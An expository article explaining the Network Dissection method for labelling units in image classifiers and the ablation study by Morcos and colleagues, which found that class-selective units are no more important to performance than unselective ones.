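# Network Dissection and the dispute over whether selective neurons matter

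## Units, directions and ablation in an image classifier

Network Dissection is a method for finding out what, if anything, the individual variables inside an image-recognition network represent. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared these variables one at a time with a large set of labelled visual concepts and reported that many of them matched one. For example, a variable might be high wherever a picture showed a lamp. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues switched variables off one at a time and found that the ones that responded most exclusively to a single category of image mattered no more to the network's performance than the rest.

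Both results bear on how researchers study networks. To find out how a network reaches its answers, they have often started by picking out individual units, seeing what activates them and naming them. Morcos and colleagues warned that this may mislead.

### From pixels to units

An image classifier assigns a picture a score for each category on a fixed list. The picture is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers, for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, the kind at the centre of this dispute, each layer runs a set of small filters across the grid it receives. A filter is a block of weights, often three cells wide and three high. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Most of these networks then replace negative totals with zero. Because the same filter runs at every position, its results form a new grid,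 called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to all of these feature maps. Training adjusts all the weights, over many labelled examples, until the right category gets the top score more often.

Much of this research uses AlexNet, a network from 2012. In the version that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues studied in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), the first convolutional layer has 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 cells, and the fifth has 256 maps of 13 by 13. The network then shrinks the maps further and passes them through two layers of 4,096 single values each before the output.

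A unit, or neuron, is one hidden variable of the network. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a whole feature map, so AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 units even though it holds 43,264 separate numbers. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, instead calls a single cell of the map a "neuron" and the whole map a "channel". A unit's activation is its value on a given input, or at a given position of an image. Morcos and colleagues average over the map when they need one number per image.

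*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures a layer as a cube of activations, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the unit. Drill through the cube at one position of AlexNet's fifth layer and out come 256 numbers. That list is a vector, a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each unit. A direction in the space is a weighted mix of units. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the layer's activations on image $x$, and $v$ for a list of weights, then the activation along $v$ is

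$$\langle \phi(x), v \rangle = v_1\phi_1(x) + v_2\phi_2(x) + \dots + v_n\phi_n(x).$$

If unit $i$ has a weight of 1 and every other unit has a weight of 0, the weighted sum equals the activation of unit $i$. A single unit is therefore a direction that lies along one axis. Most directions mix all the units, but some mixtures are still interpretable. For example, *Feature Visualization* adds a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics and gets a direction for black-and-white mosaics.

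It isn't obvious that the axes deserve special attention, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums and can use an oblique direction as easily as a single unit. But the step that replaces negative totals with zero works on each unit separately, which is at least some reason to expect training to treat the axes differently.

### What makes a unit respond, and what happens without it

In their review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) ask what features of a stimulus a single neuron represents and, separately, how relevant that neuron is to the overall computation. Neuroscientists have long studied both questions, with different tools.

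The study of what a neuron responds to, its tuning, owes most to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. In the late 1950s they placed microelectrodes in the visual cortex of cats and found cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as the 2025 review *Wider Than the Sky* recounts. Tuning is much easier to study in an artificial network. A researcher can run 200,000 images through the network and keep the few that activate a unit most. Or, as in *Feature Visualization*, the researcher can start from random noise and use derivatives to adjust the pixels until the activation is high. With either method, someone still has to look at the images and decide what they have in common, which is why the researchers in the later dispute wanted scores. Bau and colleagues measure how well the regions where a unit is strongly active overlap the regions that people have labelled with a concept, while Morcos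 and colleagues measure how much more a unit responds to one output class than to the others. These scores measure different properties, since in a network that classifies scenes, "lamp" is a concept and "bedroom" is a class.

Les
ion studies test whether a brain region is relevant to a computation. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, from 2018, traces the approach from Broca and Wernicke in the nineteenth century to the patient H.M., who suffered severe memory loss after surgeons removed part of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Brenda Milner and colleagues inferred from his case that the hippocampus plays a crucial part in acquiring new memories. A lesion can show that a function needs the tissue, whereas a recording can show only that activity accompanies the function. In a human patient, however, researchers can never quite rule out earlier damage.

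Ablation is the lesion study of an artificial network, and here the experimenter has a nearly perfect control: the same network on the same images, with and without the unit. Barrett and colleagues note that technical limits make it difficult to silence one neuron at a time in a living brain. In a network it takes a line of code. The procedure of Morcos and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Measure the trained network's performance on a set of images.
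2. Fix the activation of one unit at zero, at every position of its feature map and for every image, and leave the weights alone.
3. Measure performance again. The loss of performance is the unit's importance.
4. Restore the unit and go on to the next.

They also remove units cumulatively, in random order, and plot accuracy against the number removed. That curve describes the whole network, whereas removing units one at a time gives a figure for each unit. Any figure for importance depends on whether one counts mistakes over all classes or only one.

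Ablating a unit means fixing it at a constant so that its value no longer depends on the image. Any constant does this, but one far outside the unit's usual range would itself disturb the later layers, and the experimenter would be measuring that disturbance. Morcos and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and found that fixing units at zero did significantly less damage than fixing them at their average activations, though the average might seem the gentler choice. They used zero from then on. This kind of ablation tests only directions that lie along an axis, so they added random noise to all the units at once to test a network's sensitivity to other directions.

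A unit's selectivity does not determine its importance. A unit may respond only to lamps, but if the later layers give it weights close to zero, removing it changes almost nothing. Another unit may contribute to every decision the network makes even though the images that activate it most strongly have no recognizable theme.

Two training techniques affect how well a network performs after losing a unit, and later results depend on both. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout, which omits each hidden unit at random (with probability one half in the paper's main experiments) each time a training example is presented, so that no unit can depend on particular others being present. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced batch normalisation, which shifts and scales each unit's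 values over the current small batch of examples to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a further scale and shift that the network learns along with its weights.

### Single units before Network Dissection

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was an early challenge to the practice of interpreting a unit by the images that activate it most. This practice assumes that the units' axes are a privileged set of directions. To test the assumption, Szegedy and colleagues searched a set of held-out images for those that maximise $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $e_i$ is the axis of unit $i$, then repeated the search with a random vector $v$ in place of $e_i$.

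Szegedy and colleagues compared the top images for single units with those for random directions, using AlexNet and a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the MNIST network, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The AlexNet images showed the same pattern. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the semantic information lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units. They saw a parallel in word vectors, the lists of numbers by which language software represents words. Directions in that space carry rich meaning, but rotating the whole space would preserve that meaning, so the single coordinates probably mean little.

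This is a good control, and earlier work on top images had lacked it, but the evidence is thin. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows of images by eye. They did not count how often a unit or a random direction yielded a coherent row, or use raters who didn't know which was which. Putting random directions on a par with units would require showing that they look meaningful as often as units do, not just that some of them look meaningful. *Feature Visualization*, published in late 2017, describes an experience in which random directions often seemed interpretable, but at a lower rate than units.

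Zhou and colleagues asked whether units for objects would appear in a network that had never received a label for any object. They compared two networks with the AlexNet architecture. One, an existing model, had learned from 1.3 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 object categories. The other learned from 2.4 million pictures of places in 205 scene categories. Its labels, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", described whole pictures.

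To find out which part of an image a unit was responding to, the researchers covered patches 11 pixels square in about 5,000 positions and recorded how much the activation changed each time. They then cut out the regions responsible from the 60 images that activated each unit most and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, which ranged from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. In every layer, around 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images.

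Of the 256 units in the scene network's last pooling layer, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, with each unit responding to a particular kind. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared in the pictures (0.54). But 115 units did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to either incomplete learning or a parallel representation in terms of textures and parts, and did not claim to know which.

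Having human raters judge the images makes this much firmer evidence than relying on the judgment of the units' discoverers. It still doesn't answer Szegedy and colleagues, because Zhou and colleagues never asked the raters to judge images for random directions. They also didn't remove any units. They did simplify images step by step for as long as the network still classified them correctly, and the bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedrooms. So the network needs the bed in the picture, but this experiment could not show whether it needs the particular units that respond to beds.

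The most famous single unit of the period was in a text model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units only to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then used its activations to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A simple threshold on one unit, the "sentiment neuron", classified 92.30% of the reviews in a standard test correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They also fixed the unit's value while the model generated text. The model produced praise at +1, and complaints with an occasional cheerful sentence at −1.

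The second experiment goes further than the image work described so far because it intervenes on the unit and changes the output. Holding a unit at an extreme value shows that the unit can affect the output, but not that the model would do worse without it. Testing that requires deleting the unit, which others tried later.

By 2017, researchers had striking examples of meaningful units, but Szegedy and colleagues had made a general argument against reading anything into them. Bau and colleagues took that argument as "the default assumption" that their own method had to overturn. Morcos and colleagues could find no earlier study that had tested whether a unit's selectivity correlates with how necessary the unit is to the output. The dispute is about whether single units really match human concepts or only appear to because almost any direction would, and whether the units that do match are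 the ones the network depends on.

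## The view that single units detect human concepts

Szegedy and colleagues had compared units with random directions by eye. Bau and colleagues wanted a measure that a computer could calculate for any unit or direction over a whole collection of pictures. They treated each unit as a tool for outlining one kind of thing, such as lamps or grass, and scored how well its outlines matched ones drawn by people.

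The broader aim of Network Dissection was to measure how far a network's representation is "disentangled", meaning that each variable stands for one meaningful factor of the problem. The researchers expected no network to be fully disentangled, since earlier work had often found concepts that matched a combination of several units. They still scored single units against single concepts because they wanted to know how much of this one-to-one structure training produces without explicitly encouraging it.

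### From feature map to label

The human outlines come from Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled" data set, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections of annotated images. It has 1,197 concepts in six categories:

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
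| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

(The six counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words appear in more than one category.)

Scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture. For most other labels, people had marked the exact pixels, and software gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. One pixel can carry several labels, so a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

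The scoring needs no training. It goes as follows for a unit $k$ and a concept $c$:

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the trained network and collect the unit's feature map, $A_k(x)$.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit's activation exceeds at 0.5% of positions, counted over all the images together.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the resolution of the labels. Bilinear interpolation fills in the values between the cells, and each cell sits at the centre of the patch of image that it responds to.
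4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. These pixels form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$.
5. Compare the mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that carry the label $c$, by dividing the area they share by the area that either of them covers:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

6. Count the unit as a detector of $c$ if this score, the intersection over union, is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

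Some of the five collections lack labels for certain categories, so the sums include only images with at least one label in the same category as $c$. Bau and colleagues score a whole layer by its number of "unique detectors", meaning the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten units that detect dogs add only one to the score.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 300 pixels of a picture, a lamp covers 400, and 100 pixels belong to both. The union is 300 + 400 − 100 = 600 pixels, so the IoU is 100/600, or 0.167. Suppose a second picture contains labelled objects but no lamp, and the mask covers 100 pixels of it. The overlap is still 100 pixels, but the union grows to 700 and the IoU falls to 0.143. Activity in pictures without lamps therefore lowers the unit's score for lamps, even if its top images show only lamps.

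The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. In the first picture, overlapping 27 of the mask's 300 pixels would be enough to pass. Even good detectors score far below 1. Bau and colleagues show the two best units for house, dog, train, plant and airplane in each of three networks that classify scenes, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293. They report that moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of the networks stable.

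### What the score can find

The threshold of 0.5% limits which concepts can have detectors at all. By construction, a unit's mask covers about 0.5% of all positions. Take a concept that covers a fraction $p$ of them, with $p$ larger than 0.005, and a perfect unit, whose mask never strays outside the concept. The overlap is then the whole mask and the union is the whole concept, so

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{0.005}{p}.$$

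This reaches 0.04 only if $p$ is at most 0.125, so a concept that covers more than about 12.5% of positions could hardly have a detector, however reliably a unit responded to it. If a concept covers less than 0.02% of positions, even a mask that contains all of it is too large to score 0.04.

This simplified calculation ignores the restriction to images with labels of the right category. Within that subset, a unit may be active at more than 0.5% of positions, which would raise the ceiling. Because $p$ is the concept's share of the whole collection, a concept may fill half of every picture it appears in and still pass if few pictures contain it. The calculation should hold closely for colours, because every pixel has a colour label, so every image counts. The eleven colours average about 9% of pixels each, and a perfect detector of a colour with that share would score 0.055, which barely passes.

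In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended account of the same work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.25% to 4% of positions. They found fewer objects with the tightest threshold, while looser ones gave more units labels for colours, textures and large regions. One unit in AlexNet responded most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but at loose thresholds the best label for both was "brown". The researchers settled on 0.5% because it brings out what is particular to each unit. That seems sensible, but it means "horse" describes the second unit only where it is most active. The unit's weaker activations may follow something much less specific.

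The researchers acknowledge that the vocabulary is another limit, because a unit can't score well for a concept that Broden doesn't contain. Their example is "the corner of a room", which is hard to name but might well be useful to a network that recognizes rooms. A unit may also be too specific to score well. One that responds only to the legs of wooden stools will overlap poorly with "chair" and may not count as a detector of anything. And because the method tests units one at a time, it misses any concept that several units represent jointly. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a unit has no meaning.

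### Do people agree with the labels?

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues compared them with descriptions that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had written for the scene network's units in 2014. New raters on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and a word or short phrase. They answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the regions. Zhou, Bau and colleagues add that the raters saw human and automatic descriptions in random order and didn't know which was which.

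The first step was to find the units for which raters accepted the human description. Bau and colleagues called these interpretable, and the percentages below refer only to them:

| Convolutional layer of AlexNet | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
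| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the fifth layer, people found a theme in three quarters of the units, and the automatic label fit 71% of those, or roughly 138 of the layer's 256 units. In the first layer, the method fails more often than it succeeds. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden having too few words for simple colours and patterns.

Network Dissection's labels can differ from people's descriptions when the right word is missing from its list of concepts. It assigned "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines" and, in a network trained on ImageNet, "sky" where they had written "blue". These labels aren't absurd, but taking them literally would mean crediting the network with a concept it may not have.

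Zhou, Bau and colleagues report how often raters accepted the labels for each category of unit. Of the 194 interpretable units in the fifth layer, 114 responded to objects, and raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for them, compared with 90% of the human labels. For the 23 texture units, raters accepted only 39% of the automatic labels, compared with 96% of the human ones. For the 21 scene units, the automatic labels did slightly better than the human ones, at 86% compared with 81%. So the method is most trustworthy for objects and scenes in late layers, which is also where most of the striking examples come from.

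The raters saw only the regions where a unit was most active. Their votes therefore support the word chosen for the unit, but evidence that the unit stays inactive elsewhere has to come from the IoU. The raters also didn't judge random directions, so their ratings couldn't settle the argument with Szegedy and colleagues. Bau and colleagues used the IoU score for that.

### The rotation experiment

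If most directions in a layer match some concept, then units match concepts only because units are directions too. Replacing the units with random directions would change which concepts are detected, but the number of detectors should stay about the same. If few directions match a concept, and training for some reason aligns those directions with the units, the replacement should reduce the number of detectors.

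Bau and colleagues tested this on the fifth convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes. They multiplied the layer's activation vector at each position, $f(x)$, by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates the space without stretching it. Each of the 256 new variables is a random mixture of all the old units.

Two units are enough to see the effect. Let $a$ be the activation of a unit for lamps and $b$ that of a unit for beds. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

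$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The variable $u$ is high for both lamps and beds, so neither label fits it well. But the rotation has lost no information, because $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ equals $a$ exactly. With 256 units, each new variable can be high for dozens of unrelated things.

After the rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, $Q^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation grew. Zhou, Bau and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on 365 kinds of scene and the other on ImageNet. Both lost a significant number of detectors, and the scene network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

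None of this need affect performance. Write the original network as $g(f(x))$, where $g$ stands for all the later layers. Now define new later layers that first undo the rotation, $g'(r) = g(Q^{T}r)$. Since $Q^{T}Q$ is the identity,

$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^{T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x)),$$

and the two networks give the same answer to every image. One might object that no training run would ever arrive at such a network. Zhou, Bau and colleagues therefore kept the convolutional layers fixed, reset the three layers after them and trained those again, once on the original activations and once on the rotated ones. Accuracy, which had been 50.3% before, rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The later layers could learn from the rotated version almost equally well.

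The result is strong evidence against the claim that units are no different from random directions. It comes from the same architecture that Szegedy and colleagues had used, and the score is computed over the whole data set. Some random directions do match a concept, but they yield only a fifth as many unique detectors as the units do.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues also compared the best unit for each of five concepts with the best rotated variable. For most of the concepts, the unit did better on both IoU and the look of its top images. For heads, however, the rotated variable's top images looked highly consistent, and only its IoU over the whole data set showed that it was a worse detector. This may explain why Szegedy and colleagues, who judged by top images, saw little difference between single units and random combinations of units.

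The experiment compares units only with random directions. It does not test whether a careful search would find directions that match concepts better than any unit does, a question that later became central to the study of networks. It also covers only one layer of one architecture.

In a post announcing the paper, Bau wrote that it contradicted "prevailing wisdom" and hinted that networks may break problems down in ways people can understand. He went further in the MIT News article *Peering into neural networks*, comparing the result to the "grandmother neuron", an old hypothesis in neuroscience that a single cell might stand for a single person or thing. He suggested that networks assign a concept to one neuron where they can, rather than spreading it over many. The article notes that many neuroscientists reject the grandmother neuron hypothesis for the brain and hold that shifting groups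 of cells represent each person or thing.

An 80% drop doesn't establish anything that strong, since a unit may match "lamp" better than a random mixture of units does even if many other units also carry information about lamps. On their project page, Bau and colleagues more cautiously describe interpretable units as "just a hint". In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Bau calls the idea that one neuron represents one concept a "simplistic proposal", which he took as a starting point because it leads to measurable questions.

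### Where detectors appear

Bau and colleagues then used the count of unique detectors to compare layers and networks. In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, while object and part detectors became common in the fifth. Deeper architectures had more detectors, and ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet's objects. The researchers attribute this difference to scenes consisting of many objects, which makes recognizing objects useful for classifying scenes.

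ResNet's lead is partly due to its size. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short 2017 workshop paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, gives the numbers for objects alone. AlexNet trained on scenes had 81 object detectors covering 40 different objects, while ResNet had 774 covering only 84. ResNet's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, eight times as many as AlexNet's, so the number of different objects was about 4% of the number of units, compared with 16% in AlexNet. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the count may favour large networks, and when they divided it by the number of units, VGG scored highest.

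Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer produced more concept detectors, but only up to a point. Bau and colleagues removed the network's fully connected layers, tripled its fifth convolutional layer to 768 units and retrained it on scenes. It gained many detectors, and its accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, didn't add a significant number of new concepts. Either AlexNet can't separate more concepts than that, or separating more wouldn't help it classify scenes.

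The training task also affects which detectors a network has. Several networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors and few object detectors. Their tasks included putting the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no units for colours, which makes sense because its input contained none. Bau and colleagues conjecture that units come to represent the concepts that a network needs for its task. These comparisons fit the conjecture, but they do not show whether the networks use those units.

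In the scene network, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tracked individual units and found that some changed labels during training. One switched from detecting roads to detecting cars, and another from roads to airplanes.

They also took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained it on scenes. Of the 256 units in its fifth layer, 139 kept their concept. One of the others switched from white dogs to waterfalls, which have little in common as concepts but can activate the same filter. The researchers judged that, of the 117 units that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour, while only 13 moved to a similar type of object. Part of the score of a unit labelled "dog" may therefore come from visual patterns that often,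 but not always, belong to dogs.

Bau and colleagues trained the scene AlexNet three more times from different random starting weights and got about the same number of detectors each time. Training without dropout produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Adding batch normalisation to every convolutional layer significantly reduced the number of detectors, though accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%.

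Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation reduced the number of detectors because it puts units on a similar scale, which may make it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. If so, training would itself apply a rotation like the one the researchers had applied with the matrix $Q$. They didn't test this explanation, and the comparison involves a single architecture. But the result does show that an ordinary training technique, and not only a deliberate rotation, can produce a network with fewer detectors and no loss of accuracy.

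### Detectors and performance

Bau and colleagues conclude from the rotation experiment that interpretability is neither an inevitable result of discriminative power (the ability to tell classes apart) nor a prerequisite for it. A network can classify well with few units that match concepts, so researchers have to measure its interpretability separately.

The rotated network performs as well as the original because its later layers undo the rotation, so whatever the lamp unit contributed is still there, along an oblique direction. The argument therefore shows that a network can perform well without its concepts lining up with single units, but not that the original network would perform as well without its lamp unit. Deleting that unit might greatly reduce performance or have no effect.

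Another experiment seems to connect detectors with performance more directly. Bau and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer for a new task, recognizing human activities such as gardening and fishing in the action40 photographs. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found the same tendency on three other sets of images.

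The correlation is suggestive, but much of it may have another cause. The networks fall into two clusters, with those trained on human labels high on both measures and those trained without them low on both. Training on human labels could improve accuracy and produce object detectors without the detectors causing the improvement. The networks also differ in depth and width. The best result on action40 came from the ResNet trained on ImageNet, which has fewer object detectors than the ResNet trained on scenes. Bau and colleagues suggest that it matters which concepts a network has, as well as how many.

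In any case, this is a comparison between whole networks. It can't tell whether, within one network, the units that match concepts do more of the work than the others. Zhou, Bau and colleagues come closer to that question when they use the detectors to explain single predictions. The linear classifier's score for a class is a weighted sum,

$$s = \sum_n w_n x_n,$$

where $x_n$ is the activation of unit $n$, summed over its feature map, and $w_n$ is the weight that the classifier gives it for that class. Ranking the units by $w_n x_n$ shows which ones contributed most. For one picture that the classifier correctly labelled "gardening", the top units were detectors for a person, an arm, a plate and a potted plant. Another picture of gardening came out as "cutting vegetables", and one of the top units turned out to have responded to the ground as if it were a table.

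These explanations are easy to follow, and the arithmetic is exact. Setting $x_n$ to zero would lower the score for that class by $w_n x_n$. But it would change the scores for the other classes too, so the prediction might stay the same, and the researchers didn't check how often it would. They also chose the examples, and the weights belong to a classifier they added on top of the network, not to the network's own later layers.

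The original paper and the extended account of 2017 measure what units respond to, but neither ablates units to test what a network loses without them. Such tests came later, including some by members of the same group in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020).

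## The view that selective units are no more important than others

Unlike Bau and colleagues, Morcos and colleagues removed units and measured the damage. They began with the broader question of why some networks generalise, meaning they do well on images they have never seen, while others do not. Much of their 2018 paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) deals with this question, and the experiments on selectivity follow from the answer.

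### Networks that memorise break sooner

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that a network can learn a large training set even if its labels are random. Random labels follow no rule, so the network can only memorise them. Morcos and colleagues expected memorising to take up more of a network's capacity than learning a rule, and therefore to use more directions in the space of activations. Damage to a random direction should then be more likely to disrupt something the network depends on.

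To test this, they trained networks with different fractions of the labels shuffled, then ablated more and more units in random order. They measured accuracy on the training images, because a network that has memorised random labels has learned nothing it could apply to new images. They used three kinds of network, which they used again in the experiments on selectivity: one with two fully connected hidden layers for MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10's ten categories, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet's 1,000. All three kinds lost accuracy sooner when trained on shuffled labels than on true ones, although more shuffling didn't always mean a faster loss. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding random noise to all the units had the same effect, so the result isn't limited to directions that align with single units.

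Random labels are an artificial case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels. These networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

The area under the ablation curve is large if accuracy stays high as units are removed. Morcos and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.914 between this area and test accuracy in 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings. (A Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.) When they used the area alone to choose among 48 random combinations, their choice was on average only about one percentage point less accurate than the best one.

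Dropout gave only limited protection against the loss of units. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Networks trained on random labels lost little accuracy until the share of missing units passed the dropout rate, after which their accuracy fell quickly. The researchers reasoned that a network can guard against dropout by copying information to several units, but that training does not encourage more copies than this requires. By the same reasoning, removing a single unit will do little damage if another unit carries the same information, whatever the removed unit responds to.

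### The class selectivity index

If the networks that generalise best depend little on single units, it is puzzling that researchers had found so many striking ones. Morcos and colleagues therefore asked whether the striking units are the ones that matter. To pick them out, they adapted an index from neuroscience. For each class, they averaged a unit's activation over the test images of that class. The index is then

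$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}},$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the highest of the class averages and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean over all the other classes. Since these networks replace negative activations with zero, the index runs from 0 to 1. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active only for one class scores 1.

Values in between are harder to interpret. Suppose a unit responds equally to $k$ out of $N$ classes and not at all to the rest. If we set its highest average to 1, the mean of the others is $(k-1)/(N-1)$, and the index becomes

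$$\frac{N-k}{N+k-2}.$$

A unit that responds to 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes therefore scores 900/1,098, or about 0.82, which looks highly selective for a unit that responds to so many classes. The score would be the same whether those classes were 100 dog breeds or 100 unrelated things.

The index is much stricter with only ten classes. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit that responded equally to all the animals and never to a vehicle would be easy to label as an animal detector, but it would score only 4/14, or 0.29, towards the unselective end of the index.

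The index also depends on a unit's baseline. A unit that averages 1.0 for its preferred class and 0.8 for each of the others scores 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. Subtracting 0.8 from all its activations changes the averages to 0.2 and 0, which gives a perfect score of 1. The next layer can cancel the baseline by changing the constant it adds to its weighted sums, so the original and shifted units are equally useful to it. How useful they are depends on how much the activation varies between images of the same class, which the index doesn't measure.

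Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of information, since a unit with a little information about every class would score low. They chose it because it identifies the kind of tuning that earlier work had highlighted, as in Zhou and colleagues' object detectors and Radford and colleagues' sentiment neuron. This is plausible for the object detectors. A lamp detector that responded equally to only 20 of 205 kinds of scene would score 0.83, even though "lamp" isn't one of the classes.

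### Ablating selective and unselective units

Morcos and colleagues then took networks trained on the correct labels, ablated their units one at a time, and recorded how much the test loss rose. The test loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise, computed on images the network hasn't seen. It can rise even when every answer stays right, if the network becomes less confident in those answers. It averages over all the classes, so the experiment measures a unit's importance to the task as a whole.

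In the MNIST network, which had 128 units in each hidden layer, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, so the ranking by selectivity accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranking by importance. Many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so less selective feature maps tended to matter more. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective feature maps did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

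The figure for CIFAR-10 needs care because it pools all the layers. Selectivity rose with depth, while ablation did more damage in the early layers. Together, these trends would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any single layer. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each layer separately. The early layers accounted for the vast majority of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship.

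The later layers matter most for the dispute because Bau and colleagues had found most of their object detectors there. In those layers, selective units were about as important as the others, not less important. This is still surprising if one had assumed that a network relies mostly on the units that people find easiest to describe. But an average over 1,000 classes can hide a large loss in one of them, a possibility that Zhou and colleagues examined later in 2018 in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*.

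### Mutual information and the size of the weights

Perhaps selectivity failed to predict importance only because the index is a poor measure of what a unit knows about the classes. To check this, Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class:

$$I(C;A) = H(C) - H(C \mid A).$$

Here $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the class $C$ before seeing the activation $A$, and $H(C \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it, both in bits.

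The two measures can disagree sharply. For example, if there are ten equally common classes and units are either on or off, a unit that is on only for cats has a selectivity of 1. But it is off nine times out of ten, so it provides only 0.47 bits on average. A unit that is on for five of the ten classes has a selectivity of just 0.38, but it always halves the number of possible classes, so it provides 1 bit, more than twice as much as the cat unit.

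Mutual information was also a poor predictor of importance, although the results were a little less consistent, with some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 networks. So the main finding doesn't depend on the quirks of one index. But both measures concern only the classes, so neither would show that a unit reliably detects wheels or fur, except insofar as those features help to tell the classes apart.

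Another check used the $L^1$ norm of a filter, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Engineers who shrink networks by removing units had found that this norm predicts how much removing a unit will damage the network. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that if selectivity also predicted importance, it should correlate with the norm. They found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network.

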